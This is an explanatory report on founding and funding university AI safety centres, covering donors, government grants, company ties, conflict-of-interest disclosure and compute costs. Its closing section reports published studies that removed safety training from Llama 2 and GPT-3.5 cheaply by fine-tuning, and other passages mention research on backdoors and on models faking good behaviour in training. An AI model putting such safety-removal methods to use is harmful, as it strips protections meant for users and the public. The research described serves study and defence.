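UT Austin divided the job among three people. *Cross-Cutting Themes* names them as Brad Knox, a computer scientist who had led the original theme; Harvey Lederman, a professor of philosophy; and Kyle Mahowald, then an assistant professor of linguistics. Having a senior member helps, since an assistant professor who spends two years organising seminars may hurt their chances of tenure. Knox is a research associate professor. At American universities such posts usually come without tenure and depend heavily on grants, so the founder of a new group can be the person with the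 most to lose if the funding ends.

### First money

The $30 million gift to the New York centre pays for leaders, researchers and their projects. It came from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg and a Binghamton graduate. A separate $25 million is for the building and equipment.

Founders often find money for buildings easier to get, because politicians like to open them, but a building alone doesn't produce research. Announced money may also take a while to be confirmed. SUNY presented the $25 million as a commitment in January, but in a Q&A that spring Binghamton called it "proposed" and said the centre would use temporary premises while the university lobbied for a permanent home. As part of the deal, Binghamton agreed to bring its name and logo closer to SUNY's.

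The centre can use the gift to hire a few people who work only on AI safety or to give many existing professors a little help, but not both. If it spends the gift over ten years, it has $3 million a year, which might support three or four professors, each with students and a postdoc. Divided equally among 80 researchers, that is $37,500 a year each, less than an American university usually needs to support one doctoral student.

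Secunda has an unusual dual role. He led the centre's donors, and he chairs the board of Empire AI, the state's shared computing project, whose computers the centre's researchers will use. That may be why work on the centre moved so quickly, but it also means that a disagreement with him could threaten both its funding and its access to computing.

The sums in Texas were much smaller. On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, the foundation Good Ventures gave $885,000 over two years for safety research and field-building under Knox and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In November 2025 AHOI received another grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which the Carnegie Mellon centre also thanks for funding. A founder with a two-year grant has to start writing the next application about a year after the first money arrives, possibly before the first postdoc has published anything.

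### Hires

The quickest way to fill a new centre is to list professors who already work at the university. This costs nothing and makes the centre look active. Some of the professors may change what they work on, but many won't. Most of the 13 people listed at AHOI are affiliates of this sort, and Texas does not appear to have created a cluster of new posts for the initiative.

A grant to one professor can add more to the field. Good Ventures also paid $1.65 million over three years for research by Scott Aaronson, a Texas computer scientist who had spent time at OpenAI. *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* describes his plan to build a group of students and postdocs who would apply the theory of computation to problems such as interpreting neural networks and detecting hidden backdoors in them. He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates on this work.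 He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. The grant pays for years of work by people who might otherwise have written theses about something else, and funders should look for that difference.

Professors take the longest to hire. American departments usually advertise in the autumn and interview in the winter and spring, and the new professor starts the following autumn. A centre announced in January, like New York's, has missed that year's hiring season and can't expect many new professors until the autumn of the next year. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the New York centre in 2026 for having few people of its own.

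A new centre can hire postdocs and engineers sooner, and probably should. The most useful early hire is often an administrator, because otherwise the director spends time booking rooms and chasing invoices instead of doing research. Mark Nitzberg has done this kind of work at Berkeley's centre.

### Access to systems

The New York centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It may therefore have to take the companies at their word, although the governor, Kathy Hochul, said at the launch that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." Its researchers can presumably test any released model as much as they like, and they will have the Empire AI computers to do it. If they find that a chatbot explains how to attack a water plant, they can publish that, but they can't find out whether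 the company knew before release or whether a model it already uses internally has the same flaw.

State law will help a little. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. The centre will work with the state office that registers these developers. If that office shares the incident reports, the researchers could check whether a failure in one company's models also occurs in others', which is valuable work that few academic groups could do now. But the law does not give the centre access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute often tests such models before release, but only because the companies agree to it.

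A founder can avoid most of this problem by choosing research that needs few computers and nobody's permission, such as Carnegie Mellon's conceptual work or Aaronson's theory. A centre that wants to test frontier models should negotiate access before it announces itself, while it can still change its plans if the companies refuse. Once a governor has promised the public independent tests, the companies know that the centre needs their cooperation.

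### How many new centres there are

The number of new centres depends on what counts as a centre for AI safety. A minimum count could include only university units launched publicly since 2023 whose main research question is how to prevent harm from AI. Ten launches are easy to find: AHOI, Cincinnati's centre, the New York centre, an Institute for AI and Society at Binghamton, new units at Stony Brook and Albany, BOLD, SOFAIR, Imperial's lab with Thomson Reuters, and Dublin's institute.

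Only the first three pass, and Cincinnati's is arguable. Carnegie Mellon's conceptual centre would probably be a fourth, but its home page gives no founding date. Seven of the ten are in New York State or Britain, so they are a poor basis for estimating a national or worldwide total. The list also leaves out centres that never issued a press release.

The list shows how easily a count of announcements could mislead. In April 2025 Hochul announced $5 million for eight SUNY campuses, an average of $625,000 each. According to Pipe Dream's *BU to establish ‘Institute for AI and Society’*, the money produced the Binghamton institute and the Stony Brook and Albany units. A count of names would therefore include three new centres, and perhaps eight, from that $5 million.

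### Centres in name only

The simplest sign of trouble is that a centre has no staff of its own, meaning people whose main job is there and who would lose it if the centre closed. Everyone on AHOI's public list is a professor whose post is in a university department. That is fine for AHOI, which describes itself as building a community, but it would be worrying in a centre that claimed to test AI systems.

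A new centre needs time to hire, and its first project may then take a year, so a lack of papers means little before the third year. A long list of papers can also overstate a centre's contribution. *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's joint centre with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed 14 papers for 2026 by July. One is about making tests of AI agents harder to cheat, and another is about cultural detail in AI-generated stories. Some of these might have been written without the centre. A paper's acknowledgements usually name its funders, so they are a better guide to the centre's role than its website.

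The examples of relevant research in Binghamton's questions and answers include a robot for people with impaired vision and a framework for reducing clickbait. Both are worthwhile, but they belong to professors who were already at the university. If the centre's list still looks like this in 2029, the gift will mostly have paid for a new name for existing work.

The last sign is a mission so wide that it excludes nothing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. It opposes limiting the term to future catastrophes or treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Even this definition would exclude a model that helps doctors find tumours, because the harm it reduces comes from cancer. It would also exclude some of the medical applications on the New York centre's list.

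A broad research agenda doesn't prove that a centre lacks substance. The Center of Safe and Responsible AI at the University of Illinois, which Bo Li directs, has seven research areas, but it also names some specific aims, such as proving upper limits on an AI system's risk. A visitor could ask Li, or any director, to describe a good proposal that the centre turned down because it was outside the mission.

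## Paying for a group

Money reaches a university group as a gift or as a sponsored grant. A gift comes with few or no conditions. The university's fundraising office deposits it, and the professor spends it on whatever the lab needs, perhaps sending the donor a short summary each year. A sponsored grant pays for a specific project. The professor writes a plan and a budget, the research office signs an agreement, and the professor must then file reports and spend the money by a fixed date. A professor who finds a better problem in the second year can switch to it on gift money but may have to ask first on a grant.

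Funders use "gift" and "grant" loosely. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* describes $775,000 for Anca Dragan's lab in February 2025 as a gift, but the foundation calls its funding for CHAI a grant. It helps to ask the research office how it will classify the money, because the classification usually affects the overhead.

Overhead is the share that the university keeps for buildings and administration. Universities quote it as a percentage added to a project's direct costs, which confuses almost everybody at first. A leading American university might charge the federal government 60%. On $100,000 of salary the government then pays $160,000, so the university keeps 37.5% of the total. Many foundations pay only 10% or 15%, and a gift may carry just a small fee. Out of $500,000, a professor could spend about $312,500 if it came from a federal agency at 60%, $435,000 from a foundation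 at 15%, and $475,000 as a gift with a 5% fee. (Universities normally leave tuition out of the calculation, so a federal grant that pays for students does somewhat better than this.)

Professors prefer grants with low overhead, but the university must pay building costs such as heating whoever funds the research. A dean may therefore become less supportive of a centre whose grants cover little of those costs.

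### From proposal to first payment

Few large grants come faster than those from Coefficient Giving's technical safety call. *Request for Proposals* (2025) described a 300-word note, a reply within two weeks, then a full proposal and a decision about two months later. The foundation also had to finish its legal checks before it paid. Applicants who wrote the full proposal in two weeks could expect a decision about three months after sending the note.

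Some small funders work at a similar speed. The Foresight Institute reviews applications for its *Secure AI Grant* every quarter and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. Government funders tend to be slower. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, closed its first round on 10 September 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The winners were announced on 20 February 2026, more than five months later. The European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of individual professors, usually takes about eleven months.

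The professor's university adds a step to the application. In UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), the fundraising office told scientists to file an internal form before applying to Coefficient Giving, ahead of the university's deadlines. Departments also admit doctoral students only once a year, so money that arrives in February can't pay a new student until the autumn. Even if the funder decides quickly, a year can easily pass between the professor's first email and the first new student's arrival.

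### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public list from August 2026, and many are best guesses. They cover nonprofits and think tanks as well as universities.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
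| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The technical safety call was the easiest way for a professor to get funding from Coefficient Giving if nobody there knew them. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million in five months, on grants of $50,000 to $5 million in 21 research areas. It also offered start-up money to people still looking for a faculty job, and candidates with their own funding are much easier to hire. The call closed in April 2025.

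Since then the foundation has relied more on finding projects itself. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and staff moved some of their time from that call to looking for gaps. The technical team also makes most of its grants this way, though it drafts future calls too, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. It therefore helps a professor seeking money from the foundation to know the programme officers, which is easier in Berkeley than in Lisbon. The call that UC Santa Cruz advertised was still open in March 2026, with average grants of around $300,000, but it funds training, events and public communication, not research.

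Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academics. Its 27 safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several advisers separately estimate how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do, and software turns their estimates into suggested grants. Tallinn has a strong interest in ways to restrict AI, such as off-switches and the certification of data centres. The fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with results due from September to November, so applicants who missed them may have to wait until 2027.

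The Future of Life Institute's fellowships pay the student instead of the lab. In past rounds its doctoral fellowship covered fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year for five years, plus $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing.

### What CHAI's grants could buy

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $5,555,550 to CHAI came to about $1.1 million a year. The centre also had smaller funders, including the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, the American military's research agency (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

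The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computing research, has been paying a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 towards fees for each graduate fellow, or $53,000 a year. At that rate, the renewal would fund about 226 student-years, enough for 45 doctorates of five years each. It would fund almost the same number of doctorates at the British allowance of up to £200,000 for each student at the two new national labs.

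CHAI could support far fewer students than that, because it also pays for staff and overhead. If the university adds 10% overhead, $2.17 million of each year's money is left. Seven research fellows at $100,000 each, including benefits, would cost $700,000. CHAI also lists research scientists, an engineer and administrators, and five salaries at $150,000 would take another $750,000. The remaining $720,000 or so would pay for about 14 students. These salaries are guesses. CHAI lists at least 20 graduate students, but many of them probably have fellowships or a second supervisor who pays.

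Under these assumptions, only about 30% of the grant pays for students. That's reasonable if the funder wants research soon, since postdocs need less teaching. A funder who mainly wants more people in the field might get better value from fellowships.

A five-year grant from 2021 would have run out in 2026, unless CHAI spent it slowly or got an extension. There appears to be no public record of a second renewal. The foundation has kept paying for research at Berkeley, but through individual labs. Besides Dragan's gift, it recommended a three-year, $2,587,634 grant in May 2025 for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. The foundation may now prefer labs that experiment on current language models. It also makes some grants without publishing them, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that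 CHAI has lost its support.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Universities are slow to buy things and hire people. To employ a programmer for six months, a lab may need a job description, a pay grade, an advertisement and several signatures. By the time these are done, the student who needed help has probably written the code. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) can hire the programmer directly and place them in the lab.

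It has done this for CHAI since the centre's early days. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017, partly for contractors and part-time staff to assist the centre. A $705,000 grant in 2019 included a year's support for machine-learning researchers BERI hired, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. A later grant paid for interns' stipends, software and computing. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* gives the amount as $500,000 over two years.

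BERI also serves groups elsewhere. In September 2024 it received $30,000 over three years to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*. At $10,000 a year, the grant is too small to employ anyone, but it can cover a small workshop or a few weeks of a contractor's time, the kinds of expenses that universities take longest to approve.

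The arrangement has some drawbacks. BERI's staff may need visitor status to get into the building, and they don't get the university's job protections. The lab also comes to depend on a second organisation. If BERI closed, CHAI would have to find another employer for Russell's assistant. Much of BERI's money has come from the same foundation as CHAI's, so BERI doesn't give the centre much protection against losing that foundation's support.

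### Government money

In 2023 the NSF opened a programme specifically for this field, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with about $20 million and Open Philanthropy as a partner. It asked for strong evidence that a whole system, such as a self-driving car, would meet a stated safety standard. The programme does not appear to have opened a new round since 2024, so most American professors in the field now have to compete for general computing grants.

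NSF grants have become scarcer. By mid-September 2026 the agency had made 6,200 awards in the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). The awards totaled $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. These figures cover all of science, so they don't show how many safety projects went unfunded.

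The number of awards has fallen partly because the agency used to spread many grants over several budgets but now has to pay most of them in full at the start, according to 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese report of an analysis in *Nature*. With $10 million, an agency could once start 50 five-year grants of $1 million by paying $200,000 on each in the first year, but it can start only ten if it pays in full up front. The number should recover somewhat once the agency has paid off its old commitments. The other cause, according to the report, is that $1 billion of the $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that the core programmes couldn't use. Much of it was for a new initiative on subjects that include AI, so some AI researchers may eventually benefit.

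Computing's share of NSF research funding has also fallen. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that the agency's research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but its six traditional research divisions together lost 16%. Engineering lost 17% and the social sciences 40%. Computing also lost more than the 5% limit Congress had set on cuts.

Federal grants have also become less secure. In May 2025 Zachary Terrell, an official from the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to end, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*. That is a concern for researchers who study AI and disinformation. Under rules that the administration proposed in 2026, political appointees would also check whether research grants match the president's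 priorities, as Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* (2026) reports.

Rich universities can make up some of the difference. Harvard is putting $150 million of its own money into research, part of which will buy computing and access to commercial AI models, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard launches $150M research initiative*. It will divide $100 million of this among its schools in proportion to their federal spending, which favours subjects whose researchers were already good at getting federal grants. Most universities couldn't afford anything similar.

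The Alignment Project became the largest public scheme devoted to alignment. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants totalled £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and averaged around £450,000. The subjects were unusually varied. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, won a grant to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way of training models that should make the results easier to predict.

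Professors who missed the first round of Alignment Project grants may wait a long time for another. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The government's extra £120 million for the institute may pay for some of those. Hiring a postdoc in the expectation of winning money from a round that has not opened is risky.

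Public grants can be short. The project's four Canadian winners each get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second, plus computing resources, according to Brooks. That suits a postdoc, but a professor who used it to take on a doctoral student would have to find funding elsewhere for the other three or four years.

The European Research Council's Starting Grant, for researchers in the early years after a doctorate, pays up to €1.5 million over five years. Of that maximum, €1.2 million goes to the project and €300,000 to the university as overhead, which is a flat 25% of direct costs. Most applicants are rejected, but the grant is one of the few that are both long enough to cover a student's whole doctorate and open to unfashionable safety problems. Researchers choose the subject, and reviewers judge the science.

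### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total for the funders in the bulletin. Many people in the field worry that the same few people make so many of the funding decisions, even if they admire the foundation's choices.

The technical safety call shows how this can narrow research. In it, the foundation marked some topics as favourites and set a high bar for others, which it encouraged undecided applicants to avoid. It admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. A new professor has good reason to pick a favourite. A few years later she is an expert on it, and funders ask her which proposals look promising. Assistance games, the central idea of the Berkeley centre that the foundation had given over $17 million, weren't among the 21 areas. A professor who wanted to work on them would have had to apply under "new moonshots",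 which faced the high bar, or propose a topic outside the list.

Other sources of money can be less separate than they look. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the nonprofit research lab makes grants to academics from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it, and considers only people nominated by experts. Its founder, Adam Gleave, did his doctorate at CHAI, and one of its grants went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley. This isn't improper, since people fund researchers they know to be good. But an applicant with no connections in Berkeley could get several rejections that all reflect one group's judgement.

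The best reply is that the usual alternative was no funding. In 2016 the foundation knew of no mainstream academic of Stuart Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and no other funder was offering him $5.5 million. The foundation has also funded work outside its favourite topics, including the philosophers in Texas and the conceptual centre at Carnegie Mellon, even though conceptual research was one of the areas where it set a high bar. Government panels are biased too, usually towards the kind of work their reviewers already do.

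This dependence probably matters more in some subjects than in others. A professor of computer security or formal verification can apply to public funders that have supported her field for decades. Someone who wants to study whether models fake good behaviour during training has far fewer funders to approach, and one rejection can end the project. She would be wise to apply to the slower public schemes while a foundation is still funding her, because a second funder is hard to find in the last six months of a grant.

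Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 56% in 2026 if the bulletin's estimates hold, though its own giving would more than double. The estimates are rough; Longview's, for example, doubles its growth in the first half of the year. The next-largest newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that took its money to avoid depending on one donor would have to consider a new dependence.

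## Money and jobs from AI companies

Companies also pay university groups directly. These ties range in strength from a small gift with no conditions to a professor working for the company, and many labs have several at once.

### Gifts and student places

In July 2026, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents through its External Red Team Alliance. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. The Alignment Research Group at NYU and Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington each got $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). If every lab got the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total.

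A $25,000 gift is less than half the cost of one graduate student for a year at the National Science Foundation's rate, so a professor probably wouldn't change her subject to get it. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the gifts are unrestricted because the company doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. Microsoft is also recruiting outside specialists to help it attack AI systems, and professors who have received gifts are obvious people to invite.

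An unrestricted gift can still require an application. In one scheme, Microsoft asked applicants for a research proposal and a budget, then let the winners decide how to spend the money on the goals they had proposed.

A company can also fund an individual student. Mace AI, a Miami company that tests AI agents by attacking them, is funding a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's lab at the University of Virginia, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. The student will work on interpretability and safety, which is close to what Mace AI sells. Greg Frank, Mace AI's chief scientist, says universities produce ideas the company couldn't come up with alone.

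The gift covers 2026–27, and Mace AI may renew it. If it does not, Agarwal will have to find money for the rest of the doctorate, so both he and the student have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can instead pay into a pool and let somebody else choose the projects. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. Only four were universities: Caltech, Illinois, Toronto and Morgan State. The Toronto project is about how groups of AI agents punish members that break the rules.

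A pool makes it harder for a company to pick its own critics if the people running it are independent. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran this pool until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, then took over. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems. An applicant whose work might embarrass one of the four companies has reason to ask who reviews the proposals.

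Britain's Alignment Project, which OpenAI contributed to, is more independent of AI companies because a government institute runs it. But Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon is on both OpenAI's board and the project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

### Stanford's membership programme

In an industry membership programme, companies pay a university centre a yearly fee for events, recruiting and contact with researchers. The Stanford Center for AI Safety offers three levels of membership.

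| | Supporter | Associate | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Talks, online discussions and annual summit | Yes | Yes, and may nominate speakers for the online discussions | Yes, and may nominate speakers for the online discussions |
| Publicity | Logo on display | Also a spotlight at the summit | Also keynote recognition at the summit |
| Discount on some executive courses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
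| Access to students for recruiting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arranged meetings with professors | No | Yearly | Twice a year |
| Research themes to engage with | None | One | Two |
| Work with several research groups | No | No | Yes |
| Research or a scholar supported in the company's name | No | No | Yes |
| Place for a visiting scholar | No | At extra cost | At extra cost |

The centre would like members to stay for three years, though they renew each year, so a strategic member might spend $900,000 over that time. A supporter mostly gets events and publicity. An associate pays $100,000 more and can also meet students before rival employers do and have some involvement in one research theme.

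Strategic members also get what Stanford calls "direct influence on research direction". They work with professors to define major projects around their own safety problems. Any member can request that additional money go to a particular subject or professor, but the programme's director decides.

Stanford shares all results that members pay for with the other members and the public, and it releases the software as open source. This rule is valuable because it stops members from burying bad results or keeping good ones to themselves. But it doesn't affect which questions the researchers ask. A carmaker could help define a project on faulty sensors, and researchers might never study how drivers misunderstand its cars, even though no one had hidden any results.

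The danger seems modest for now, because none of the three members Stanford lists (Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI) trains frontier models. Stanford calls the first two "core" members and NRI an "associate". These labels don't quite match the price list, so it is unclear what each member pays. The danger would be greater if a frontier lab paid $300,000 a year, since the centre's professors also study the safety of language models.

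### Joint papers

When university and company researchers write a paper together, the company's staff help shape the research question and may need permission to publish the results. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that 1,919, or about 9%, were joint papers. University researchers led most of them.

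Research on language models and their predecessors is more closely tied to companies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing had a company author. By 2024 the share was more than one in three. Company researchers alone wrote fewer than 3% of all the papers, so about a quarter had both company and non-company authors.

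### Professors with company jobs

A professor with a dual appointment either holds a company job alongside her university one or takes leave from the university to do it. Sam Bowman went on leave from NYU in the summer of 2022. NYU's *Sam Bowman* page lists the leave as lasting "through at least Spring 2025", and he is still at Anthropic in 2026. A professor's university lab can keep raising money while she works at a company, as Anca Dragan's Berkeley lab did from Open Philanthropy while she was at Google DeepMind.

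Kolter kept his job at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and he became chair of its safety committee. He, his colleague Matt Fredrikson and their student Andy Zou also founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Marco Pavone is a professor of aeronautics at Stanford and a researcher at Nvidia. Azalia Mirhoseini, also at Stanford, founded the company Ricursive Intelligence. Both are affiliated with the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

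University rules mostly limit the time a professor spends on outside work and require her to report it. Stanford allows a full-time professor 13 days of consulting a quarter. The University of California allows most professors 39 days in an academic year, which is the same rate, and about a day a week is usual at other American universities. A company post that takes more time generally requires leave. Universities tend to grant leave for a year or two at a time, but they can keep extending it, as in Bowman's case.

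A limit on days of outside work is a poor measure of a conflict of interest. A seat on a company's board may take less time than advising a hospital, but it creates a far greater conflict if the professor's lab tests that company's models. Universities can add conditions, such as having a colleague supervise the students involved. They rarely publish those conditions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether they exist.

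### Does company money change the research?

Evidence on whether funding influences research findings is much better in medicine and nutrition than in AI. Bosten and Kleinberg report that studies funded by drug companies tend to favour those companies. In nutrition, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high in papers funded entirely by industry as in papers with no industry funding.

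There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety papers. The best-known early work on AI, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), counted financial ties. It checked whether 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had, including 19 of the 33 (58%) who had written about AI ethics. Counting past jobs and funding during a professor's own training raised the figures to 84% overall and 97% for those who had written about AI ethics.

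The 52% figure leaves out 118 professors for whom there was too little information. If none of them had company funding, it would fall to 29%. The gap between 52% and 58% could easily be due to chance, because the ethics group had only 33 people. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the writing of professors with and without company money.

Abdalla and Abdalla worried mainly about which questions researchers choose. The tobacco industry's research council boasted of spending more than $130 million on independent science. Much of that science was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the harm done by smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies are doing this deliberately, but they think professors who need the money may drift towards questions the companies find acceptable.

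Later studies of AI have been larger, but they still provide little evidence on whether company funding changes findings. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of those from 2018 to 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding, but the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that funding explains 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. They also call company-funded research insular because it disproportionately cites other company-funded papers, although by their own measure publicly funded papers cited each other even more disproportionately.

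The most careful study of company ties and research topics is about social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. Papers on why people share false news had more company ties than expected, and papers on how the platforms work had fewer. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users, but the study can't show whether companies influenced researchers' choice of topics or funded people who already had those interests.

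The evidence on AI topics is weaker. Yamauchi and Katsurai found no significant difference in content between joint papers and others, though a broad comparison of subjects could miss a slant within a subject. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company safety papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Universities may neglect these areas because outsiders can't see how people use the products, which is also why universities need companies.

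The risk of biased findings is probably greatest where AI research resembles a drug trial, such as when a professor tests a funder's model or a safety tool the funder sells. She can choose the prompts, the rival models and the number of attempts, and small choices can change the ranking. But if she publishes the prompts and the model is still available, a sceptic can often repeat the test in days, while repeating a drug trial can take years.

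### The case for company ties

Companies control the strongest models, the records of how people use them and usually the training data. In Microsoft's announcement, Nicolas Papernot argues that partnerships give researchers the access they need to understand frontier models and judge the risks. Even Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without such access. Roger Grosse's work on training data depended on access from Anthropic that no grant would have bought.

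Company staff also know which failures happen in practice, and they can fix them. Florian Tramèr's lab in Zurich designed its defence for AI agents with people at Google, who could use it. A professor working alone can only publish a defence and hope that companies adopt it. Joint papers can also be critical of existing work. Tramèr has worked with company researchers on attacks against published defences.

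Many graduates want jobs at frontier labs, and a company that employs people trained in safety is likely to make better decisions about what to release. If every principled professor had refused a seat on OpenAI's board, someone who knew less would hold it. Some people also return to universities with experience that few university researchers can get, as David Duvenaud did when he went back to Toronto from Anthropic.

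Company support also makes a group less dependent on a single foundation, and it can come as equipment, such as the computing Nvidia pledged to British researchers. All these arguments are stronger for joint papers and periods spent inside a company than for membership programmes. Stanford says its members bring real problems to work on, but its published terms don't give researchers access to a member's systems.

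### How to read a paper's disclosures

- **Start with the authors' affiliations, including the footnotes.** Students often do the work as company interns but list their university first.
- **Read the acknowledgements as well as the conflict-of-interest statement.** Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify a company tie somewhere in 20% of the papers they checked, but only 13% had an explicit declaration of competing interests.
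- **Don't rely on "no competing interests".** Of the 227 social media papers that said this, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. A missing statement means even less. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main language-processing association didn't require one.
- **Look up the senior authors' CVs.** *Nature* asks about the past three years and *Science* about the past five, which is a sensible period to check. Unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting may not appear anywhere.
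- **Compare the funder with the product under test.** Money from a rival matters too.
- **Find out who supplied the model and who could have stopped publication.** If the paper doesn't say, email the authors.
- **Check whether the prompts, code and raw answers are public.** If they are, the funding matters less, because anyone can look for a slant.
- **Look at the lab's other papers.** One paper can't show what a group avoids. Five years of papers on a company's competitors and none on the company might.
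- **Give credit for awkward detail.** Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose a paid talk at Amazon, conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, and a $50,000 Meta grant from which the co-author named on it received nothing. Authors who list things that small have probably not left out anything large.

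## Getting compute and access to models

Nearly every safety experiment needs compute, the processing power, mostly from graphics chips (GPUs), used to train and run AI models. Some experiments also need a company's permission or its private information, which a grant can't buy. A student with a laptop and a few hundred dollars can do more than people tend to assume, though how much depends heavily on the kind of experiment.

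### What four kinds of experiment cost

The simplest kind of access is sending prompts to a company's model and studying the answers. The company runs the model on its own chips and charges by the amount of text. The Princeton tests of AI agents cost about $1.84 a run, while a single question to a chatbot usually costs a few cents at most. Agents cost more because they send the history of the task back to the model at each step. In a 50-step task, the research group pays for the first page of text 50 times, though companies discount text they have just processed.

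Fine-tuning requires a model that the researcher can alter, usually an open-weight one. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, using one GPU and less than $200 for each model. One GPU was enough because they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The same year, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues used such a service to undo much of GPT-3.5's safety training with ten examples, for under 20 cents. But the company sees every example and can refuse the job.

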